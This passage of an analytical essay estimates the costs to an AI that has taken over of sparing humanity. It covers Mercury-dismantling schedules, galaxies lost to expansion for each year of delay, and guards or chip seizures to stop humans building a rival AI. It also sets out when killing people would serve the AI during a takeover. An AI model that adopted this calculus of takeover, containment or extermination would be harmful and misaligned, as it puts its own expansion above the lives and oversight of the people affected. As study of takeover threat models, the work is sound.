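The schedule is based on a few round-number assumptions. A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors becomes useful power at Mercury, and a tenth of that power goes into lifting material. Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors. Turning rock into a working collector in the right orbit takes five years.

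With these numbers, growth is very fast. Sunlight at Mercury is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth, so the first square kilometre of collectors yields about three gigawatts of useful power. A tenth of that power can lift about 34 kilograms of rock per second, or five million tonnes in five years. Half of that rock is enough to make nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors. About six of these nearly 700-fold increases would produce enough collectors to surround the Sun.

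Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. Unless the AI left a gap for Earth's light, the collectors made from that material would eventually block the Sun. If they started work as soon as their material left Mercury, daylight on Earth would hardly change until about year 27 and would be gone by year 31. But the design allows five years for processing the material, which would move the darkness to roughly years 32 to 36.

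Going from one square kilometre to a full swarm in 36 years takes about 55 doublings, or one every eight months. This is at the slow end of Binder's range for industry on Earth, although the two estimates rest on unrelated evidence. The agreement is encouraging but shouldn't count for much, because Armstrong and Sandberg were asking what known physics would allow, and they chose the five-year processing time without designing the factories.

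Their schedule also omits a serious heating problem. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that beaming so much power to a small planet would melt the launching machines. Even if the waste heat only equaled the energy used for lifting, Mercury would have to radiate that heat while its surface stayed cool enough for the machines to work. With the surface at 4,000 kelvin, around the highest melting point of any known material, dismantling the planet would take about 50 years at full power. At 2,000 kelvin, where much of Mercury's rock and iron would already be melting, it would take about 850 years. Heat would begin to limit the pace of the work about two decades into the project.

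An AI could avoid most of this delay by using much thinner mirrors, which might need less than 1% of Mercury's mass. Even if half the rock were waste, the AI could lift enough in under a decade with the surface at 2,000 kelvin, or in about 140 years at a more practical 1,000 kelvin. The blogger also suggests mining asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they are spread out. A researcher who rebuilt the 2013 model wrote in a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that dismantling Mercury was unlikely. The researcher had tried asteroids, orbits closer to the Sun and different construction times, but withheld the results, partly because they worried about showing that swarms were easier to build than people thought.

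The starting size matters more than the 31 years in estimating how long sparing Earth would delay the AI. One square kilometre of panels is a very small start for an AI that controls Earth's industry, and it could send more without ruining the planet. A thousand square kilometres, at one kilogram per square metre, would weigh a million tonnes. Even at ten billion joules per kilogram, delivering them would take only about a week of civilisation's present energy supply. With a doubling every eight months, the delay rule implies that sending a thousand times as much would save the AI six or seven years.

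### Would leaving Earth early slow the AI down?

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, thought it could matter a great deal whether the AI began its swarm at full speed with material from Earth or started on the Moon and then moved to Mercury, where some delays would be harder to avoid. Greenblatt replied that he guessed leaving Earth intact would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. He also suggested that the AI could keep growing on Earth and shelter people partway through.

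Arnold's concern is reasonable if sparing Earth means starting again with a few machines on the Moon. But an AI that ruins Earth also has to expand into space to keep growing. Fewer than eight doublings after the 1% level, its waste heat would be enough to raise a black sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun to 100 °C. If it stops expanding on Earth at that point, it then sends some fraction of its industry into space. Machines that tolerate more heat would allow a few more doublings first.

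A second AI stops expanding on Earth at the 1% level and immediately sends the same fraction of its smaller industry into space. If machines multiply as fast there as on Earth, its space industry grows more than 200-fold while the first AI is still filling up the planet. When the first AI then expands into space, the two have space industries of the same size. The first has far more factories on Earth from which to send more machines, but the second has been sending them the whole time and could send nearly everything it makes, since it isn't expanding on Earth.

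The delay therefore depends mainly on how much more slowly industry would grow away from Earth. If it doubled every six months on Earth but once a year in space, eight doublings would take eight years instead of four, a delay of about four years. Greenblatt's upper figure of three years would be right if each doubling took about four and a half months longer in space. The delay would stay under a year only if each doubling took no more than about six weeks longer.

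Industry in space would have some advantages. Panels in orbit can collect sunlight all day, the light near Mercury is much stronger, and low gravity makes material easier to lift. But many industrial processes on Earth depend on plentiful air and water, and some ingredients may be scarce on the Moon or a particular asteroid. Zhu and Zhu also note that a vacuum carries no heat away by contact, so the AI would have to build radiators covering several square kilometres to cool large computers in orbit, though it would have plenty of room for them.

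Preparation would shorten the delay. If industry doubles every six months, the AI has more than three years before its heat reaches the 1% level, and it can design and test its space factories during that time. A direct flight to Mercury takes a few months, and one to the Moon takes a few days. An AI that waited until Earth was overheating would lose much more time. Greenblatt's estimate of under a year seems plausible if industry can double in a month or two almost anywhere. With Binder's doubling time of four to eight months, the upper figure of three years is a safer guess.

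### Shelters halfway through

Shelters let the AI keep using Earth, so it can rely less on fast growth in space. It can't build them at the very beginning, because growing people's food under lamps and supplying the energy they use today would take several times the world's present energy supply. The best time to build them is later, but before the heat has killed everyone.

There appears to be enough room between those limits. At the 1% level the AI has 1,740 terawatts, and growing food under lamps and meeting humanity's current energy use would take up to 100 terawatts, or about 6% of that. If building and running the shelters took the same share of its factories, the rest of its industry would be 6% smaller than otherwise. By the delay rule, that would delay the AI by about 16 days if industry doubles every six months, or a month if it doubles every year. If the shelters took a quarter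 of its factories, the delay at the six-month pace would be about two and a half months.

Moving people could take longer than building the shelters. The world's airlines carry about five billion passengers a year, so they would need about 19 months to move eight billion people. A fleet 20 times as large could do it in a month. Shelters near where people live would reduce travel, but they would need strong cooling once the surrounding air became too hot.

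Shelters in space would avoid that problem. Lifting eight billion people out of Earth's gravity would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ joules, or five hours of the AI's power at the 1% level. Including the vehicles and energy losses, the total might be a hundred times greater, or about three weeks of power. The AI would need a vast number of spacecraft, but it would be building many anyway.

These calculations support Greenblatt's claim that shelters would probably delay the AI by less than a year. His guess of under a month holds only if the shelters are built and people moved into them without problems while most of the AI's industry keeps growing. People may refuse to go, and some would be hard to find. The AI would have to work around them, remove them by force or let them die.

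### Why scanning might save little time

Arnold was surprised that Greenblatt thought keeping people physically alive might take at most a thousand times more resources than scanning them. But with either option, the AI mainly loses time, because it has to reach people before its industry kills them.

Scanning people's brains would require building scanners instead of homes and farms. Nobody knows how long a full brain scan would take. If each took a day and the AI wanted to finish within a month, it would need about 270 million machines, three times the number of cars the world makes in a year. If scanners were no harder to build than cars, an industry a hundred times as large as today's might make them in under two weeks, similar to the 16-day delay from building shelters in the earlier example. More complicated scanners could take longer to build than the shelters.

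The AI would also have to know how to scan a living person well enough to preserve the mind. If it couldn't do this by the time Earth started to overheat, it would have to wait or keep people in shelters until it could. It could save some time by preserving people's brains first and scanning them later, when it had far more machines, but it would still have to reach all eight billion people before the heat killed them.

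## How many galaxies a delay loses

While an AI delays leaving to protect people, space keeps expanding, and the most distant galaxies it could have reached pass out of range. The loss can be calculated from the rate of expansion, but it also depends on what other civilizations exist and how space expands in the future.

### Why some galaxies are out of reach for good

Gravity holds galaxies together in groups, but the space between groups is expanding, so a group twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Astronomers discovered in 1998 that this expansion is speeding up, which they attribute to dark energy, an unexplained property of empty space. Ord uses the standard model of cosmology, in which the density of dark energy stays constant as space expands. In that model, the distances between groups eventually double every 12 billion years.

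The limit on travel is easiest to see with comoving distances, which are measured at the universe's present scale. A galaxy ten billion light years away today stays at a comoving distance of ten billion light years, however far it recedes. Light travels one ordinary light year per year, but once space has doubled in size, that is only half a comoving light year. If space doubled every 12 billion years starting now, light leaving Earth would cover about 8.7 billion comoving light years in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and so on. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion comoving light years.

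The exact limit is

*r* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*)

from now into the infinite future, where *c* is the speed of light and *a*(*t*) is the size of space compared with today. Ord gets 16.5 billion light years. This is a little less than 17.3 billion because space now grows by a larger percentage each year than it will later. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe are within that distance.

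### The loss for each year of waiting

A probe that leaves a year late misses the first year of its journey, which is worth one light year at today's scale. The reachable radius therefore shrinks by one light year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost is three times the share of the radius lost:

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Each year of delay loses about one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable region. Ord calculates that the region contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion, so the loss is about three galaxies a year. His published figure of one part in five billion, which also appears in *The Precipice* (2020), is the same fraction rounded.

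| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 part in 2 trillion | 0.009 | 500 million to 50 billion |
| One month | 1 part in 66 billion | 0.3 | 15 billion to 1.5 trillion |
| One year | 1 part in 5.5 billion | 3 | 180 billion to 18 trillion |
| Three years | 1 part in 1.8 billion | 10 | 550 billion to 55 trillion |
| Thirty years | 1 part in 180 million | 95 | 5.5 trillion to 550 trillion |

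The range for stars is wide because nobody knows how many stars the region contains. The figures are also averages. Galaxies go out of reach a whole group at a time, so the AI would lose nothing from most one-day delays and an entire group from a few.

On these figures, a delay of about two days still loses a trillionth of the galaxies, and a delay of about five and a half years loses a billionth. A three-year delay would therefore stay within Greenblatt's limit of a billionth for an intact Earth, but a thirty-year delay would exceed it. If building scanners delayed the expansion by two weeks, brain scans would lose the AI about seven trillionths of the galaxies, well above his figure of one trillionth.

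The galaxies lost to a delay are the ones the AI would have reached last. Ord calculates that a traveller at light speed gets to half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. A short delay removes galaxies from the final 1%, and by the time the AI could have reached those, most of their stars still shining would be small, dim red dwarfs.

### Slower probes

The AI's probes would travel slower than light, perhaps much slower, but this makes little difference to the share of galaxies it loses. If they travel at a fraction *f* of light speed, they get *f* times as far as light would, and a year's delay shortens their reach by *f* light years. The two effects cancel out, so the loss is still one part in 5.5 billion.

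The number of galaxies lost, however, falls sharply at lower speeds, because it depends on the cube of the speed. At 10% of light speed, the AI can reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, and it loses about one for every 300 years of delay. An AI willing to give up a fixed amount for human survival, say one galaxy, would wait a year if its probes flew at a tenth of light speed, but not if they flew at nearly light speed.

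This calculation assumes that the probes maintain their speed. A coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. According to *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022), an object launched at 10% of light speed can travel at most 260 million parsecs, or about 850 million light years. That is roughly half the distance it would cover at a constant speed. Ord suggests breaking the journey into shorter trips and building up speed again at each stop.

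If the AI's slow probes coasted all the way instead, a year's delay would lose it about one in six billion of the galaxies it could reach. The loss is slightly smaller because a probe that leaves later is still at full speed when an earlier one has already begun to slow.

Ord's proportions hold for probes travelling at about 2% of light speed or faster. Below that, the result depends on how galaxies cluster near the Milky Way, and below about 0.2% a probe may never escape the Milky Way.

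### Stars that burn while the AI waits

A delay also wastes starlight in the galaxies the AI still reaches, because it reaches each one later. By Ord's figures, the stars in the reachable universe give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or 1.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules a year. The region's total energy is about 10⁷⁰ joules, so a year of starlight is roughly one part in 10¹⁶ of it. But most of that total is dark energy and dark matter, which nobody knows how to use.

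The Sun has about five billion years of normal life left, so an AI that could only collect its light would lose about one part in five billion of that light by arriving a year late. For stars like the Sun, burning therefore roughly doubles the loss from delay. Small red dwarfs last for trillions of years, so the share they lose each year is hundreds of times smaller.

An AI that could take stars apart would lose much less. The Sun turns about seven parts in 100 trillion of its mass into light each year. If the AI fused the Sun's hydrogen itself, a year of sunlight would use up about one part in 75 billion of the available energy, less than a tenth of the loss from expansion. Ord mentions that matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, several times more than fusion, so with that method the starlight wasted during a delay would hardly matter.

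An AI that wanted as much computation as possible might save its fuel for hundreds of billions of years, because the universe is cooling and erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures. Ord notes that other researchers dispute how much the AI would gain by waiting. If the strategy works, arriving a year late is no loss in itself, but the AI would still want to leave promptly to reach the galaxies and stop their stars from burning fuel.

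### Other civilisations on the way

Ord's total assumes that nobody else has claimed the galaxies. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy and stop only when they meet one another. They argue that humanity appeared surprisingly early in the universe's history, and that grabby aliens would explain this, because a civilisation like ours can arise only in a region these aliens haven't yet taken.

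"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Even Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding alien civilisations now control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity or its successors could meet one between 200 million and two billion years from now. If these estimates are right, an AI from Earth would get at most a fraction of a percent of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord estimates are within reach.

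A delay would lose a larger share of this smaller total. Suppose two civilisations start a distance *D* apart, expand at the same speed and keep whatever they reach first. They meet halfway. If both expand at nearly the speed of light and one starts a year late, the border moves half a light year towards the late one. If it has neighbours on every side, the radius of its territory shrinks from *D*/2 by half a light year, so it loses about 3/*D* of its volume, with *D* in light years.

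The table applies this to the galaxy density that Hanson and colleagues use. The middle row uses the estimate in the essay *Beware Cosmic Errors* of roughly one such civilisation per million galaxies.

| Galaxies per civilisation | Radius of its territory in light years | Share lost by a year's delay | Time to lose one galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 230 million | 1 part in 150 million | 1,500 years |
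| 1 million | 490 million | 1 part in 330 million | 330 years |
| 30 million | 1.5 billion | 1 part in 1 billion | 34 years |

Rivals therefore multiply the share of galaxies that a delay loses by between five and 36, but cut the number lost at least a hundredfold. In the middle case, a delay of only four months loses a billionth of the galaxies, and a three-year delay loses about nine billionths. Leaving Earth intact would then lose a larger share than Greenblatt's estimate, though still less than a hundred-millionth. At half the speed of light, the shares in the table would be half as large.

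These figures depend on a speculative model. Astronomers have seen no grabby civilisations, though Hanson and colleagues argue that the aliens would expand so fast that they would arrive soon after their light, leaving few observers time to see them first. The model also treats humanity's place and date as typical of where and when such civilisations begin, which is hard to check with one example. Even if the numbers are right, neighbours might settle their borders by force or negotiation, and a year's head start could then matter more or less than the simple rule implies.

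### If dark energy is weakening

The limit on travel exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating, and recent measurements have raised doubts about that. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) is mapping almost 50 million galaxies to trace how fast the universe expanded at different times. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) combined DESI's first three years of data with measurements of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The results favoured dark energy that changes over time, and is apparently weakening today, at 3.1 sigma. Sigma measures how far a result lies from what chance would normally produce, and physicists usually want five sigma before they claim a discovery. Adding data on supernovae, exploding stars used to measure distances, raised the figure to as much as 4.2.

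Later work has mostly weakened the case for changing dark energy. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, merged two of the main supernova collections and found a 3.3 sigma preference for it, but a Bayesian comparison, which penalises a theory for its extra adjustable numbers, gave it only weak support. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), using South Pole Telescope data, found that two of the three supernova collections now give less than 3 sigma. Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, replaced data from the Big Bang's afterglow with measurements of how gravity slightly distorts galaxies' shapes, and found 2.4 sigma.

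The signal could also come from a wrong assumption about gas in the early universe. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) finds that the signal disappears from the combined DESI and afterglow data if this gas scattered more of the afterglow than cosmologists usually assume.

Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is very convinced by DESI's result, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the team has misinterpreted it. A constant dark energy density is still a reasonable working assumption, but it is less secure than when Ord wrote.

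Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. Constant dark energy has a *w* of −1. Ord explains that as long as *w* stays below −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. Camilleri and colleagues put today's value at about −0.86. If *w* stayed at that value forever, the reachable radius would be about 21 billion light years instead of 16.5 billion. The AI could then reach twice as many galaxies, and it would lose about five of them, or one in seven billion, by delaying a year.

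But the measurements suggest that *w* is rising. *A DESI universe with time-dependent dark energy is 119 Myr younger* (2025) gives the density of dark energy, compared with today's, that follows from DESI's description:

*a*^(−3(1 + *w*₀ + *w*ₐ)) × e^(−3*w*ₐ(1 − *a*))

Here *w*₀ is today's value of *w*, and *w*ₐ describes how it changes. With the values Camilleri and colleagues found, *w*₀ = −0.86 and *w*ₐ = −0.60, dark energy falls to 43% of its present density when space has doubled in size, and to less than 1% when space is five times as large. Matter would then dominate again, and the expansion would slow.

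*Percolation of 'Civilisation' in a Homogeneous Isotropic Universe* (2023) points out that a civilisation can eventually reach every region of a universe dominated by matter. In such a universe, the AI would lose no galaxy permanently by leaving a year late.

The formula describes the past and may not hold in the future. Physical theories of dark energy give different forecasts. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (de Souza, Rodrigues and Alcaniz, 2025) fits a model in which acceleration ends in roughly three billion years and the limit on travel disappears. The model fits the data about as well as constant dark energy, but no better. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) fits another in which the universe stops expanding and collapses 33 billion years after the Big Bang, about 19 billion years from now.

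| Future of dark energy | Reachable radius in light years | Share lost by a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Constant density | 16.5 billion | 1 part in 5.5 billion |
| *w* stays at −0.86 | About 21 billion | 1 part in 7 billion |
| Dark energy fades away | No limit | None from expansion |
| Collapse in 19 billion years | Very roughly 19 billion | About 1 part in 6 billion |

The last row is a crude estimate that assumes space stays near its present size until the end. Even so, none of these futures makes the loss from delay much larger than Ord's figure, and in one of them expansion causes no loss.

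Even with unlimited reach, the AI's resources might be limited. Ord points out that matter may decay before travellers arrive, and that in a large enough universe the AI would eventually meet other civilisations on every side. How much it lost by waiting would then depend on those civilisations, as in the grabby model.

### Delay compared with risk

The best-known argument about what delay loses, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), is much older than this debate. It estimates how many potential human lives are lost while the stars' energy goes unused. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, has 10¹³ stars, and that each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations per second. If a human mind needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once, and each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lifetimes. Counting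 only biological humans, he still estimated a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

Bostrom asked what people should do if they wanted as many worthwhile lives as possible. The loss he described came mainly from unused energy, not from galaxies receding out of reach. An unaligned AI might fill its galaxies with things that have no value by his standard. Delaying it would then lose nothing by that standard, though the AI itself would still lose from the delay.

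Bostrom's reasoning about priorities does carry over to an AI that is patient and has linear returns. He concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a disaster could lose everything while a delay loses only a tiny fraction. He estimated that reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. Using Ord's figures, it would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

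For the AI, a year's delay is as bad as an extra one-in-5.5-billion chance of losing the whole reachable universe. A one-in-a-billion chance that surviving humans would build a successful rival would therefore be worse for it than a five-year delay.

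## What it costs to guard against humans building a rival AI

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence would have a reason to kill people even if it had no use for Earth's energy or matter, because they might build another superintelligence. He accepts that humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but he thinks the next one people built could be a real problem for the first.

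The AI could guard against a rival AI built by humans by watching everyone, or by making all its machines strong enough to withstand whatever people produced. Surveillance would have to catch every attempt to build a rival while people actively worked against it. Soares thinks killing people would be much easier than either option, and he suspects that an AI would do so to remove the threat before it was ready to use their atoms.

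An AI with no reason to keep people alive would do whatever was easier. An AI with a weak reason would need to know how much harder it would be to spare people and guard against them building a rival. That depends on the resources the safeguards would use and what the AI would lose if they failed.

### What the guards would use

Shulman, replying to Soares, said the AI could keep several superintelligent police for every person and use little energy compared with what people's own bodies use. The police could also run people's homes and local technology, so the AI would need some of them anyway. They would be copies of the secure machines it used everywhere else, so it wouldn't have to invent anything new.

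A capable mind can run on about 20 watts, as the human brain does. Five AI guards that efficient would together use about 100 watts, the same as the body of the person they were watching. Today's computers are far less efficient, and a server with eight of the best AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts.

| Guards for each person | Power for each guard | Total power in terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
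|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 watts, like a human brain | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10 | 100 watts, like a human body | 8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 10 kilowatts, like an AI server today | 800 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 10 kilowatts | 80,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Shulman's comparison with human bodies holds only if the guards are about as efficient as brains. But even a thousand servers for every person would use less than half the power in the sunlight that falls on Earth. The guards' bodies wouldn't need much material either. Ten robots per person, at 100 kilograms each, would weigh eight billion tonnes. That is a little over four years of the world's steel production, but only one part in 40 billion of Mercury's mass.

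These amounts are trivial for an AI with a Dyson swarm, but not for one that has just taken over. Ten 100-watt guards per person would need more than 40% of the energy civilisation uses today. Once the AI's industry had grown a hundredfold and its heat equalled 1% of Earth's sunlight, the same guards would need less than half a percent of its power. Guards as wasteful as today's servers would still use nearly half of that power, and their heat would eventually warm the planet by about one degree unless the AI ran their minds off Earth.

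For a patient AI, the main loss from guards would therefore be a short delay while its industry was small. If industry doubled every six months and the guards tied up 1% of it, the AI would fall less than three days behind and lose about one part in 760 billion of the reachable universe. It could probably stay within that 1% from the start by using cameras and software instead of robots. At $100 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost 0.8% of the world's income.

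### The chance that the guards fail

Guards might not stop every attempt to build a rival, so the AI also has to count what it could lose if they failed. The full cost of security, as a share of everything the AI could obtain, is

*g* + *p* × *s*

Here *g* is the share of the AI's resources that it spends on guards, *p* is the chance that people build a successful rival anyway, and *s* is the share of the AI's resources that the rival would take.

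Christiano argued that both parts would be tiny. He thought the AI would use much less than a trillionth of its resources and leave humanity much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of seriously inconveniencing it. But if the inconvenience meant losing everything, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would be a thousand times worse for the AI than using a trillionth of its resources. It would be as bad as a delay of five and a half years, which is 66 times the one-month delay that Christiano guessed would be the AI's main loss from sparing people.

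His position is still consistent, because he said "much less" about both figures, and a serious inconvenience need not be a total loss. But the chance of a total loss would have to be well below one in 66 billion for security to be the rounding error he describes.

For a patient AI with linear returns, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything would be as bad as waiting about 5,500 years. Protecting the climate or moving people into shelters would delay it by only days or years, and losing a few billionths of one star's light would matter far less than those delays. The remaining risk of a rival could therefore outweigh the AI's other losses, even if guarding against one used almost no resources.

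The AI might be able to make the risk very small without using many more resources. Suppose it had three safeguards, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and a rival had to get past all of them. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. A fourth safeguard like these would reduce it to one in a trillion and take a third more resources.

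But real safeguards often fail together. Shulman's guards would be copies of a common design, so a flaw in one might be in all of them, and adding more copies wouldn't help. The AI would also struggle to check such a low estimate, since it couldn't wait to see how often a one-in-a-trillion accident happened. The estimate would depend on the AI's reasoning being right, and there might be more than a one-in-a-billion chance that even a superintelligence had overlooked something.

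In another LessWrong discussion about guarding humans, one participant thought the threat was so hard to estimate that it might cost the AI many orders of magnitude more than killing everyone. The participant was confident that an army of a billion soldiers would barely notice an army of a hundred, but less sure that an AI could so easily dismiss a superintelligence with a trillionth of its computing power.

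The risk of sparing people is only the amount by which their survival raises the AI's chance of facing a rival. A reader of Soares's essay argued that an AI should worry mainly about the successors it builds itself. These might not share its goals, and they would be stronger potential rivals than anything people built, because the AI would be far better at building powerful AIs. The reader thought people could catch up only if AI progress stopped soon after reaching superintelligence. Someone else replied that the AI could face both problems at once.

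Humans could build a rival AI, but a superintelligence that protected itself against its own successors would already have much of the protection it needed against that rival. If its risk of losing everything were one in a million without humans, and leaving them alive added one in a trillion, only the added risk would count against sparing them.

### Once the probes have left

The AI has the most to lose while all its machines are in the Solar System, because a rival that defeated it there could take everything. Once its probes have settled other stars, it could lose the Solar System and still keep the rest. Ord compares a civilisation with many separate settlements to a species, which can outlive any one of its members.

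The table shows how much a one-in-a-million chance of a successful rival would matter, depending on how much the rival could take.

| What a rival from Earth could take | Share of the reachable universe | Delay that would be equally bad for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, because the probes haven't left | All of it | 5,500 years |
| The Milky Way | 1 part in 17.5 billion | 10 seconds |
| The Solar System | 10⁻²¹ or less | Less than a billionth of a second |

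Even if people were certain to build a rival that took the whole Milky Way, the AI would lose no more than by leaving about four months late. If it could protect everything beyond the Solar System, it would have almost no security reason to remove people once its probes were safely away.

But a head start might not be enough to protect distant galaxies. If the AI's probes travelled at 99% of the speed of light and a rival launched its own a year later at almost exactly light speed, the rival's probes would overtake the AI's about 100 light years from Earth and could reach the most distant galaxies first. The AI could respond by building faster probes at its outposts, which a radio warning would reach before the rival did. The stake would therefore fall sharply after departure only if the AI's probes were close to the best anyone could build, or if the AI could keep improving them.

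Ord notes that war or ideology in one settlement could also affect others for as long as they remained in contact. He expects the expansion of space to isolate groups of galaxies from one another in about 150 billion years, after which a disaster in one group could no longer reach the rest.

### How long the guards would have to last

In the LessWrong discussion about guards, the same participant doubted that guards could contain people for as long as life could survive in the universe, which the participant remembered being estimated at 10³⁶ years. In that time, an exceptional person might work out how to build an AI without the guards noticing.

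If the AI wanted to keep the total chance of a successful rival below one in a billion for 10³⁶ years, the average chance each year would have to be below one in 10⁴⁵. For the five billion years of normal life the Sun has left, the yearly limit would be one in 5 × 10¹⁸. It is hard to imagine how the AI could be confident of meeting either limit.

But the AI needs such strong protection only until its probes are safely on their way. Starting from today's energy use, it would need about 44 doublings to capture the Sun's entire output, which would take 22 years at six months per doubling. To keep the total risk below one in a billion over that period, the annual chance of failure would have to be below one in 22 billion. This is still demanding, but the guards would have to work that well for decades rather than for the lifetime of the universe. Afterwards, the AI could tolerate a much greater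 chance of failure because it would have much less to lose.

The participant also thought that essentially as much value would be lost if humanity survived only as long as the Sun as if it went extinct. This is a judgement about what would be good for humanity, and it doesn't make the guards any harder for the AI to maintain.

### Before the AI is secure

Everything so far assumes that the AI can already control people at little risk to itself. A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* warned against confusing that situation with the earlier transition, when the AI's dominance is incomplete. Christiano likewise thinks killing people would mainly help an AI that was still too weak to contain them.

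In 2026 the writer John Clark Levin disputed Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, partly through runaway industry. Levin argued that the death toll would be either low or almost total, because people who saw during the transition that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them to end the threat.

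Levin thinks the AI would have to care about people to just the right degree for them to die only as a by-product of industry. It would have to care enough to disarm them without killing them, even if killing them was easier, but not enough to mind when its factories killed billions.

Levin compares this with other systems that hold up under pressure and then fail suddenly. Hospitals can keep deaths low in an epidemic until they have too many patients, and an army can protect civilians until it collapses. Levin also points out that most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

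Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a small remnant surviving under total control, an 8% chance of a death toll between 1% and 99%, and a 63% chance of a lower toll. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. That figure makes sense if almost none of the lower-toll outcomes involve a takeover. But if even ten of those 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the expected toll after a takeover would fall to about 70%. A takeover would kill few people if the AI could contain them safely and had some reason to keep them.

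Levin's point about resistance is persuasive if people can still hurt the AI, but the comparisons are weaker. An AI could stop fighting once people were no longer dangerous, whereas nobody chooses how hard an airliner hits the ground. Human wars usually end with many survivors on the losing side, because the winner can get what it wants without killing everyone. The AI would have reason to kill the survivors only if it thought their chance of building a rival was worth removing.

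Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its losses so carefully. Current models that defy people often seem confused or act out a malicious role, and Levin expects more powerful ones to have some of the same faults. An AI like that might kill people even if doing so endangered its own plans, so even if sparing humanity took few resources, that would offer little protection.

Greenblatt expects fewer deaths because mass killing could itself be risky for the AI. An AI that was gradually gaining power might do better to continue quietly, since killing large numbers of people could provoke a stronger response and make the result less predictable. It might also need human allies for a time. He cites AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AIs slowly gain control. In his reading, mass killing would have hurt their chances early on and made almost no difference by the end.

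Greenblatt also takes some encouragement from the fact that coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people. A critic replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI wouldn't need them. Greenblatt answered that the rulers of mineral-rich countries also need few of their citizens, but he conceded that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps coup leaders. Leaving aside worlds where industrial expansion causes extinction, he estimates that the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

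The security formula partly supports his argument. If trying to kill everyone raised the AI's chance of defeat by one in a million but removed a one-in-a-billion threat, the AI would lose a thousand times as much as it gained. But an AI already at war with humans, with a 10% chance of losing, could gain a great deal by killing people if this made defeat much less likely. Greenblatt accepts that a weaker AI would probably kill a larger share of the population.

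This suggests that the purely defensive motive for killing people would be strongest either during an open conflict that the AI might lose or after it had won but before its probes had left. In the second case, it could kill people with little danger to itself, and it would still have the whole reachable universe to protect. Guards would use few resources at that stage, but even a very small chance of their failing could matter more to the AI than all the energy and matter on Earth.

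A very sudden rise to power would make it easier for an AI to guard against humans. Another reader of Greenblatt's essay argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about countermoves, while one that pulled far ahead almost overnight could leave people alive with hardly any effort. Christiano and Greenblatt both consider such a sudden jump less likely than MIRI does. The slower progress they expect would make guarding against humans harder for the AI, even though they expect sparing people to take few of its resources.

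### Taking technology instead of lives

An AI could stop humans from building a rival without killing them, by destroying all of their technology. One reader of Soares's essay suggested that this would be easier than killing everyone. People 200,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, and eight billion people living as they did wouldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. The reader admitted that the result might be just as bad for most people, because they depend on global supply chains to survive. The world had only about a billion people in 1800, before tractors and artificial fertiliser, so most of today's population would starve without the AI's help.

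Taking only the computers needed for advanced AI would do much less harm. Another reader thought the AI could easily seize all the graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, without killing anyone, and that fear of a rival would be its sole reason for killing people only in a narrow range of circumstances. Seizing the chips might even save resources, because the AI could use them itself. It would then have to prevent people from making replacements, but the most advanced chips come from a few enormous factories, which are much easier to watch than eight billion people.

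A critic replied that people who had built one superintelligence and were still trying to build a friendly competitor would very likely provoke the AI into crushing them. That seems right if the AI left them the means to succeed. If it controlled every large computer and chip factory, people might want to build a rival but have very little ability to do it.

AI models that anyone can download make this kind of control harder. By 2026 companies had published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of many powerful models. Closing a few laboratories wouldn't stop people from building on these models, because many people already have copies. But they would still need computers to run them, and turning a published model into a superintelligence would probably take a great many chips. Controlling the chips would still give the AI most of the protection it wanted.

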